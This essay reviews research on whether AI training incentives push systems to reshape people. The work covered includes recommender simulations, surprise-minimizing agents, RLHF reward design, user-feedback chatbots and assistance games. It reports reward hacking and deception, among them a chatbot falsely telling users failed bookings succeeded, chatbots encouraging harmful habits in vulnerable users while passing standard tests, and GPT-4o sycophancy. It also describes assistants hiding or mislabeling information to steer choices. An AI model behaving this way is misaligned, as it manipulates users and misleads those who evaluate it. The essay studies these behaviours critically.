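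Two control experiments tested this. In one, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm replaced the copying and maximized the total reward over each interval. It produced failures only when the interval was longer than one round, so looking further ahead is enough to reveal the incentive. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, without a second layer of training. In 10 of 30 runs it failed, and the agent kept cooperating most of the time, because its current and previous actions were usually the same, which distorted the estimates. These failures required a special starting setup, including one invented memory of defecting, and without such a setup the agent always learned to defect. They still show that setting an algorithm to ignore the future doesn't guarantee that it will.

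As a countermeasure, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. With 100 learners and 100 copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every round. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of plain training. But with only 10 learners and copying after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

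### The simulated news recommender

The same paper includes a toy model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users become more loyal to the site if the top article interests them and less loyal if it doesn't. Seeing a topic at the top also makes that type of user more interested in it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which selected learners for accuracy every 10 steps.

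Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. If ten types were equally common at first, this collapse would reduce the entropy of the next visitor's type from about 3.3 bits to zero.

Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because more accurate ones might change their users more for reasons unrelated to selection. Population-based training caused less change than plain training below 60% accuracy and more change only above it. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

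Context swapping didn't work here. It had little effect on how much users changed with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning without population-based training. The technique needs the copies of the site to stay alike, but they drift apart as the recommender changes their users. A recommender that moves between copies then meets audiences it hasn't learned to predict.

These early results come from a model that Krueger and colleagues call extremely crude. The experiment shows that a different training method can increase how much users change when the score is the same. It can't show that real users would change, because Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules under which recommendations change users. The results also held only if the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

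This kind of selection can happen without population-based training. Suppose a company runs several recommenders on separate groups of users for a year and keeps the one that predicts clicks best. If one has made its group more predictable, the company will tend to choose it, even if gradient descent never gave any of the recommenders an incentive to make users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but it has the features that made their learners fail.

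Reinforcement learning over a long horizon doesn't need a second layer of selection, because it is designed to take later consequences into account. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm to play air hockey against another robot that aimed away from wherever the arm had last blocked. The arm received reward only for playing well over many rounds, not for influencing its opponent or making it more predictable. It learned to predict how its blocks would change the opponent's next shot, and to block in ways that led the opponent to aim where the arm could defend best.

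### Rewarding predictability on purpose

Some researchers have added a predictability reward deliberately. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, trained agents to keep their surroundings familiar. As an agent acts, it builds a model p of how likely each state of its environment is, based on what it has seen so far in the episode. If d is the true distribution of states under the agent's current behavior, then

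entropy of the state = −E[log d(s)] ≤ −E[log p(s)]

where E is the average over the states s that the agent encounters, and the right-hand side is the model's log loss. An agent can therefore push down an upper limit on the entropy if its reward at each step is

reward = log p(s)

Besides improving its model, the agent can choose actions that lead to more likely states. Suppose it has been warm on eight of the last ten steps and cold on the other two. A warm step now earns log₂ 0.8, or −0.32 bits, while a cold step earns −2.32 bits. After another warm step, the model raises the probability of warmth to 9 in 11, so the next warm step earns slightly more.

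The agent also sees its model's current parameters, so it can learn to accept surprise now for a more predictable future. In one game, enemies chase the agent until it gets through doors that move between episodes. With a bonus for exploring, the agent learned to search for the doors and reach a safe room, although this was more surprising at first than staying put.

In Tetris, where falling blocks keep disrupting the board, an agent rewarded only for familiarity learned to play almost perfectly, doing as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, and simulated humanoid robots fell less often. Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the player acts and an agent can avoid surprise without learning anything useful.

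SMiRL found that an agent's starting expectations can act as a goal. A Tetris agent whose initial model was filled with a picture of a particular arrangement of blocks moved the falling blocks to reproduce it. If such an agent observed people, it could have a similar incentive to make them fit its expectations. SMiRL's experiments involved only games and simulated robots.

### The office-energy controller

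Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied the method to a simulated office. Each day, a controller sets hourly electricity prices for the workers, who shift their use to cheaper hours. Its main reward is for lowering the building's energy bill, and Arnold and colleagues added a smaller reward for unsurprising energy use:

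total reward = energy reward + α × surprise reward

surprise reward = −Σ [log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²]

The sum runs over the hours of the day. For hour i, sᵢ is today's use, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of use in that hour over the days so far. The squared term penalizes a day that differs from the usual pattern, and the log term rewards use that varies little from day to day. Halving the standard deviation removes 1 bit of entropy from that hour's use.

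Here the predictability reward applies to people. Arnold and colleagues say that minimizing the controller's surprise means minimizing day-to-day changes in people's energy use. They say this also benefits the workers, because it adjusts their habits within a stable system and spares them from making sense of an unstable one.

With the added reward, workers' energy use had lower entropy throughout training. The controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 simulated days (one sentence in the paper gives about 60,000), compared with about 110,000 without the added reward. Both controllers ended up with the same energy reward.

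The surprise reward worked best with a weight α of about 0.12 and had no noticeable benefit at 0.01. At 0.25 and above, the controller settled on a poorer policy and did worse than one with no surprise reward. Arnold and colleagues suspect that too much emphasis on avoiding surprise kept it from exploring.

The controller also moved energy use into the hours just before the expensive period, creating a large spike at the same time every day. This spike is highly predictable and cheap for the building, but it would strain the electricity grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues reply that the problem comes from both rewards leaving out the strain on the grid, not from the surprise reward, and that a better reward could spread the use out. This is fair, because the energy reward alone also favors moving use out of expensive hours. Still, the surprise reward did nothing to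 discourage the spike and favored repeating the same pattern every day.

The workers were simulated, and their rule for responding to prices made their behavior easy to shift. Arnold and colleagues were preparing the controller for an experiment with real office workers, who might ignore the prices, resent them or find ways around them.

### Partners who stop changing their minds

Robots that work with people face a similar difficulty, because their partners keep changing strategy. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, took the method from the air-hockey experiment and added a reward for keeping the partner's strategy the same:

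total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

In most of the experiments, the robot sorts its partner's behavior into a few strategies. The stability reward is −1 if the strategy has changed since the last encounter and 0 if it hasn't. This is close to a reward for low entropy, and a partner who never changes strategy satisfies both. But a partner who strictly alternates between two strategies loses the robot a point every time, even though anyone who knows the pattern can predict them perfectly.

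Wang and colleagues use volleyball to argue that consistent behavior can help both partners. When the ball falls between two teammates, either could go for it, and they may lose the match if one keeps switching between going for it and stepping back. If one player visibly steps back each time, the other learns to take the ball. Often several arrangements are equally good, and a team only needs to settle on one.

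One of the method's seven simulated tests is a driving task in which a fast car has to pass a slower one with an obstacle ahead. If the fast car moves into the left lane early enough, the slower car's driver learns to keep right at the next encounter. Otherwise, that driver tries to cut the fast car off in whichever lane it used last time. Only the fast car with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision.

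In another task, a robot must reach a goal that a speaker names in a changing code. The speaker keeps the same code if the robot takes a detour to go near the speaker. The robot with the stability reward learned to take the detour after about 250 encounters, and then learned the code. A robot trained with the earlier method and no stability reward began taking the detour after about 1,250 encounters, but the detour lowered its task reward and it stopped taking it. The task reward alone favored influencing the speaker in the long run, and adding the stability reward led training to find that behavior and keep it.

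In one of the simpler tasks, the robot did best with β between 0.4 and 0.8. Below that range it didn't learn to stabilize its partner, and close to 1 it neglected the task.

Wang and colleagues used programs as partners and measured only the robot's reward, so their experiments don't show that the partner benefits. The argument that the partner does benefit is convincing for volleyball, where both players want to win the point, but weaker for four of their seven tasks, which they based on games of pursuit and evasion. In those tasks, the robot tries to get close to a partner who moves between hidden locations, and it succeeds by getting the partner to stay in one place, which would leave a person who was trying to get away worse off.

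## Does training on human approval favor approval that is easy to forecast?

SMiRL and the methods that followed it deliberately reward predictability. Developers who train chatbots on human approval don't aim to reward it, but RLHF uses a reward model to predict human choices, and such predictions score better when the choices vary less. Whether this can raise a chatbot's own score depends on whether its answers can affect the people who judge them, and on exactly what that score measures.

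### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which a language model learned to imitate. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers written by models. Every pair in a ranking counted as one comparison, so nine answers gave 36.

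The developers then trained a reward model to give each answer a score r that forecasts these choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the forecast is a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A score gap of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring answer a 60% chance, and a gap of 2.94 gives it a 95% chance. Training minimizes the log loss of these forecasts, which is the entropy of the raters' choices plus the reward model's error. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison divided raters to the same degree, about 84% of them would favor the same answer each time, and even a perfect reward model would have a loss of about 0.64 bits per comparison.

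Finally, the chatbot, which researchers call the *policy*, wrote answers to new prompts and received

reward = r − β log(π / π₀)

where π is the probability that the policy now gives that answer and π₀ is the probability before this stage of training. On average, the second term is β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. An answer that training has made ten times as likely loses 2.3β points. This KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to forecast. It limits changes in the chatbot and has nothing to do with how varied people are.

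The developers freeze the reward model during this stage, so no rater reads the new answers. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, no path leads from the policy's answer through a rater's mind to the reward. Each episode also ends after one answer, so the policy gains nothing if a reader later becomes easier to please. The policy can still exploit the reward model's mistakes, including quirks the model picked up from raters, but that is different from giving raters new quirks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned early on that RLHF gives models an incentive to exploit such mistakes.

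### How raters can become easier to forecast

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Raters then read many of the chatbot's answers and may come to expect its style. As with the café app, ordinary retraining doesn't reward the policy for changing raters' taste, but selecting among several versions of the policy could. This feedback loop was weak for InstructGPT because most comparisons involved answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

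Raters respond to their circumstances. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which annotators changed their judgments because they believed they were teaching an AI system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to audit whether changes in a rater's state during a session distort the labels, and whether the reward model inherits the distortion.

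Developers can also choose raters who are easier to forecast. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that developers typically screen raters for agreement with each other and with experts. Suppose 80% of applicants prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones. If a company hires only the first group, the entropy of its raters' choices falls from 0.72 bits to zero. The applicants' preferences stay the same, but those who prefer long answers no longer influence the chatbot.

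Screening doesn't always work this way. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for how closely their rankings matched the researchers', but also for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Raters in a separate, unscreened group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened raters did. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help, but taking the majority view of three workers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

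The clearest evidence that raters can become easier to forecast comes from experiments designed to make them so. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare short routes in a delivery game. One common forecasting formula predicts that people will prefer the route that collects more points, and another predicts that they will prefer the route with fewer bad decisions. To make people's choices fit one of these formulas, the researchers displayed the relevant number next to each route, trained people to compute it, or reworded the question. They then measured that formula's log loss on the choices.

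Showing people the number lowered the loss for both formulas, and so did training them to use it. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the training still worked for the points formula but not for the decisions formula, possibly because the second task tired them. The experiments don't show whether the loss fell because people's choices became more regular or because they moved closer to the formula. The interventions were meant to change how people express their values, not the values themselves, and in several conditions they led to better learned rewards. Making raters more predictable can therefore help an AI system learn what they want.

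Live feedback from users gives a chatbot more ways to exploit the weaknesses of the people judging it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot generally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But a user tells the chatbot about herself, reacts to its answers and comes back.

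### High approval and predictable approval

Suppose training raises the chance that a user approves of a chatbot's answer from 60% to 95%. The entropy of her reaction falls from 0.97 to 0.29 bits, but only as a by-product of rewarding the chatbot for her approval. A system rewarded only for forecasting her reaction would do just as well if she approved 5% of the time, but the chatbot would do far worse. Raising her approval rate from 5% to 50% would increase the chatbot's reward, even though it would make her reaction as uncertain as possible.

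In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to forecast whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a message. They then trained versions of the chatbot on a mix of this forecast and scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version trained with the most weight on the heart forecast received 28% more hearts than the baseline.

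But hearts are rare, so they became slightly harder to forecast as they became more common. The rate rose from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, which increased the entropy of the reaction from about 0.011 to 0.014 bits. If the only goal had been a low forecasting loss, a chatbot that never received a heart would have been better.

The chatbot did exploit its reward, by saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version trained hardest for hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The chatbot was creating the situation in which people give hearts, which it could do without changing what they like.

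Standard reward models favor broad approval, because comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with enough data such a model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose including this information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the reward model scores the answer lower than one without the information, because four in five users prefer the latter. Rewarding broad approval is different from rewarding predictability, because an answer that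 everyone rejects gets the lowest score even though its rejection is easy to predict.

### Penalties for spread

Some reward designs directly reward predictability. A common one subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from the average score, as in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). For example, if people rate two answers out of ten, the penalty for each could be half its standard deviation.

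| Ratings | Average | Spread | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 6, half give 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| Half give 10, half give 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |

The bland answer gets the higher reward, although the other has a higher average rating and half of its readers think it is perfect. A standard reward model trained only on comparisons between these two answers would score them equally, since each is preferred half the time. The penalty also creates an incentive to change people. If the divided readers all came to rate the second answer 6, its reward would rise from 5.5 to 6 even though its average rating would fall from 7 to 6.

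Real disagreement often looks more like the second row than the first. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined datasets in which several people judged the same answers, and found that the judgments often formed clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average.

However, the spread in these formulas usually measures how much reward models disagree with each other. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and penalizes answers on which their scores differ, so that the policy can't exploit one model's mistake. These differences can be large. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions. On a 20-point scale, the median variance of their scores for an answer that people had preferred was 3.81 for chat and 5.14 for safety questions, or a standard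 deviation of around two points.

With enough data, ten reward models would all learn that the divisive answer averages 7, so a penalty on their disagreement would not lower its score. The same penalty could lower the score of a new kind of joke that every reader would love, because the training data contained nothing like it. The penalty pushes the policy toward familiar answers, and more data can remove this effect even if readers' tastes stay the same. When data are scarce, however, the penalty can also fall more heavily on answers that divide people, because split votes make the training labels noisier and can cause the reward models to differ more on those answers.

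Some methods also penalize real disagreement. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer and gives extra weight to the low end. An answer with a cluster of high ratings and a cluster of low ones therefore scores below a consistently rated answer with the same average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also model disagreement that would persist even with unlimited data.

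The training data mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, which conflict on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its estimated range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. Penalizing disagreement makes sense when some people find an answer useful and others find it dangerous, but the same formula would also penalize a political argument or a poem that divides its readers.

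Published accounts of deployed systems describe neither kind of penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a single score per answer as the standard, and Meta's heart-trained chatbot used weighted scores with a KL penalty. Penalties on the reward model's own uncertainty are well established in research. Hahami and colleagues argue that a variance penalty is useful only if it tracks that uncertainty. Companies publish little about how they train their latest models, so some may use penalties they haven't disclosed.

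Developers can also take disagreement into account without penalizing it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) train reward models to forecast both the average opinion and how much opinions vary. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two AI judges. When they strongly disagree about an answer, it receives the average reward of its group, so training doesn't push the policy toward or away from that answer.

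### Gaming the feedback of simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran an early experiment on what happens when users supply the reward. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with users simulated by language models, who gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on the most positive and most negative conversations, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped improving.

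In the first of four settings, therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to give it. In the political setting, it learned to agree with even extreme views. In the third setting, the chatbot learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. In the last setting, users who were unsure about doing something harmful rated the chatbot better if they went ahead and enjoyed it, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

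The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from hints in their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored no differently from the original chatbot on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead started talking users out of traveling.

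These experiments show that a chatbot trained on user feedback can find and exploit weaknesses in how people give it. They don't show that the chatbot makes people more predictable, because the simulated users followed fixed instructions and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. When the chatbot picks out the vulnerable 2%, it is modeling people better, as the café app does when it uses the time of day.

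The researchers also did not measure entropy. The chatbot made users more likely to take harmful actions, but that may not have made their choices more predictable. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. As Carroll and colleagues observe, no system can get a person addicted in a single step, so a longer horizon gives a system more opportunity to change people. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show more harm.

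No real users took part. However, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from the same period, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

### Sycophancy outside the laboratory

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too much. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

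According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

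Before the release, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. This is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a chatbot more agreeable. But the users already liked agreement, and OpenAI didn't report whether their reactions became easier to forecast.

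*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one of its three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to make amends, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Yet participants across the experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more.

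Cheng and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people reward agreement and training then produces more of it. OpenAI's experience supports the claim that feedback makes a model more agreeable, and the experiments support the claim that an agreeable model changes its users. Neither shows the whole loop, because the experimenters didn't retrain their chatbots on feedback from the changed participants. They also measured average shifts in judgment, which could leave people's later choices either more or less varied.

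*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's advice than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

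The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group and was no less intellectually humble. Over the three weeks, both groups felt increasingly understood by their chatbots, though the feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so approval can grow with use even when the system isn't learning anything about the user.

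In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, so a company that had to offer everyone the same chatbot would have a reason to pick it. But people's choices still had up to 1.45 bits of entropy, compared with 1.58 if all three had been equally popular, so it would still have been hard to predict any one person's choice.

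## Does an assistant that infers preferences gain from simpler people?

A chatbot trained for approval is scored on how people react to its answers, whether or not the answers help them. An assistance game scores the assistant on how well things turn out by the person's own standards, so the assistant has to work out those standards, which is easier when people want simple things. Whether the assistant has a reason to make people simpler depends mostly on whether it can change what they want.

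### Knowledge as a means

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, write the reward that the human and the assistant share as

R(s, a_H, a_A; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_A are their actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences, which only the human knows. Both players can change the state of the world, but nothing in the game changes θ.

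The assistant therefore can't make anyone's preferences simpler, though it will do better with a user who nearly always wants an aisle seat than with one who might want anything.

The assistant also earns nothing for knowing θ itself. Suppose a travel assistant has one seat to book. Both players get 1 point if the traveler gets the kind of seat she prefers and 0 otherwise, and asking her subtracts 0.2 points because it interrupts her. If the assistant thinks aisle and window are equally likely, guessing earns 0.5 points on average and asking earns 0.8, so it asks. If it is already 90% sure, guessing earns 0.9, so it books the seat with 0.47 bits of uncertainty left. With three or more seats to book, asking earns more even at 90%, because one answer applies to all of them. Asking a question that affects no booking only loses points.

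### How much a choice reveals

Designers sometimes reward learning directly, because planning far enough ahead to see what knowledge is worth takes too much computation. The usual measure is *information gain*, the fall in a system's uncertainty about a hidden quantity after an observation. For a preference and an action, it is

information gain = H(preference) − H(preference | action)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is a conditional entropy. A second form of the equation is more useful here. The uncertainty about the preference and the action together is the same whichever comes first:

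H(preference) + H(action | preference) = H(action) + H(preference | action)

Rearranging gives

information gain = H(action) − H(action | preference)

The first term is high when the assistant can't tell in advance what the person will do. The second is the noise in her behavior, meaning the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew her preference. For the traveler, with aisle and window equally likely, the numbers are:

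| How she picks a seat | H(action) | H(action given preference) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the kind she prefers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The kind she prefers 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| At random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always the aisle, whatever she prefers | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A system scored on forecasting choices would do best with the traveler in the last row, who is perfectly predictable. An assistant scored on information gain learns nothing from her, and does best when a traveler's choices vary with her preference and nothing else. Information gain therefore rewards low entropy only to the extent that it favors less noise.

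An assistant can often reduce noise in a person's answers by changing the question instead of the person. If a robot asks someone to choose between two options she likes equally, her answer is random. A method that rates questions only by how unpredictable their answers are to the robot would rate this one highly. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used information gain to choose questions that people could answer easily, and found in simulations and a user study that robots learned people's preferences faster. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that volume removal, a leading earlier method, sometimes picks questions with equally good options.

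### Robots that get people to reveal themselves

A robot can also learn about people by acting on them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated self-driving car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. The car held a belief b, a probability for each possible state of the driver, and received

reward = H(b now) − H(b after the driver reacts) + λ × driving reward

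where the driving reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions and λ sets its weight. The car learned by edging into the driver's lane, braking in front of her or creeping into an intersection. Attentive drivers reacted to this, while distracted ones tended to carry on. On an open road both kinds drive much alike, so the car's probing made drivers' behavior more varied.

Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones, averaged over the probing car and one that only observed. The probing car's estimates were more accurate in both conditions. For safety, it also backed off when the driver seemed distracted.

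Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, but they admit that probing might change it, for instance by making a defensive driver aggressive. Suppose half of drivers are defensive and half aggressive, and hard braking makes all of them aggressive. A car whose model included this effect could brake and become certain of every driver's style. Its uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0, so it would earn the same reward as if it had discovered each driver's original style, without learning what that style was. The same could happen when designers reward an assistant for certainty about its user, as some have done with language models.

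Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have robots steer people toward "critical decision points", where different goals call for different next actions. In their cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, which only the person knows. The robot starts with steps that many recipes share, such as fetching common ingredients. The person then has to do something more specific, such as putting kale in the pan, which points to a stew, or in the bowl, which points to a salad.

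With simulated cooks, this method took an average of 0.70 steps more than the 18.7 the recipes required. A version that ignored earlier actions took 9.46 extra steps, and a method that updates its beliefs without steering people toward informative choices took 11.0.

The information-gain method from the driving study, adapted to cooking, took 7.02 extra steps. Ghose and colleagues explain that it prioritized certainty too early, which could commit the robot to the wrong meal. In one real-world trial, the robot fetched an onion for a smoothie. This fits the idea that knowledge is useful only as a means to an end, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the method was designed for driving.

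The second task was hide-and-seek. The hider followed a secret route and took evasive action when it saw the robot. The robot showed itself to drive the hider toward a place where the possible routes split, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went. In real-world trials, it caught the hider after 27 time steps on average. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing the hider took 24 steps longer.

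Neither task required the robot to simplify anyone's goal. The cook still made the meal she had chosen, and the hider's route was already fixed. Being understood helped the cook but hurt the hider, so a robot that only learns about a person can still work against them. The evidence about people is limited because the humans were either simulated or played by researchers. The method also assumes that people never make mistakes or change their goals partway through.

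### Withholding information for the person's benefit

An assistant can have reasons to show people less even when it fully shares their goals. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for this *observation interference*, which means taking an action that leaves the human less informed when another action would have informed them better and otherwise had the same effects.

An assistant may hide things to pass on what it knows. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, and it has no way to tell her, so it removes the rest from the list. This reason for hiding things disappears if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can send her messages freely, though Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and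 may be misunderstood. They also point out that a person who knows how the assistant filters the list learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole withholds nothing, though a single action may.

An assistant might also mislead a person to find out what she wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers that differ only in their brand of processor, which she barely cares about. She cares much more about whether a computer has graphics chips, and the assistant will need to know this for later jobs. It can mislabel one of the computers as having graphics chips and see which one she picks. Her choice then gives the assistant information about how much she values graphics chips. The assistant doesn't need to mislabel anything if the two can exchange messages freely. It also wouldn't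 need to if she used her choice as a code, but then she would sometimes have to pick the computer she likes less.

The remaining reason, and the one most relevant to predictability, is that some people make mistakes, and an assistant can help them by making their decisions easier. Emmons and colleagues use the formula that reward models use for raters, but multiply the difference in value by a number β. A higher β means fewer mistakes. For example, a person with β = 1 is choosing between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0 points, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a short summary, which only identifies the better setting, or the full manual, which also includes how much better it is.

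With the manual, she picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86 points. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 points as far as she knows, so she picks it 98% of the time and averages 3.93 points. The assistant therefore does better by showing her the summary.

The summary also makes her more predictable. To an observer who knows the facts, the average entropy of her choice falls from 0.43 bits to 0.13 because she makes fewer mistakes. The assistant gets no direct reward for this drop in entropy.

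The benefit depends on the example's numbers and on its formula, under which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the better setting were worth 0.1 or 2.5 points, the manual would earn her 1.18 points on average and the summary only 1.02. The example presents the manual as long and easy to misread, but its length doesn't affect the calculation. However, Emmons and colleagues prove that for any β there is some game in which the assistant must withhold information to get the best result.

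Better communication doesn't remove this reason, which can arise even when neither player has private information. It disappears only if the person stops making mistakes. Someone who always chose correctly would average 4 points with either page.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for two of the products and can hide products from her.

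When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products. This amounts to choosing for her, and it cut the entropy of her choice from about 2.3 bits to zero. When she chose more carefully, hiding four products wasted what she knew, so the best policy hid fewer. The simulation scores only the value of the product she gets. An assistant trained for *empowerment*, which rewards keeping people's options open, would lose reward for hiding products.

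### When the assistant can change what people want

People's preferences change, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for this by letting the human's preference differ from round to round. But an assistant has a reason to simplify people only if its own actions affect what they want.

Suppose the traveler wants an aisle seat on half of her trips and a window seat on the other half, with no pattern that the assistant can detect. As before, the assistant earns 1 point for the right seat and loses 0.2 for asking a question, so asking before every trip earns it 0.8 points a trip. Now suppose it can talk her into always wanting the aisle, but loses 1 point, once, for doing so. It then earns 1 point a trip without asking. If she takes more than five trips, its total is higher than if it had asked before each one.

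The assistant could do equally well by persuading her to always want the window, as with the viewer who liked both football and cooking. The shared reward now includes a reward for predictability. This incentive depends on the penalty for asking questions. Without a penalty, the assistant would have no reason to change her.

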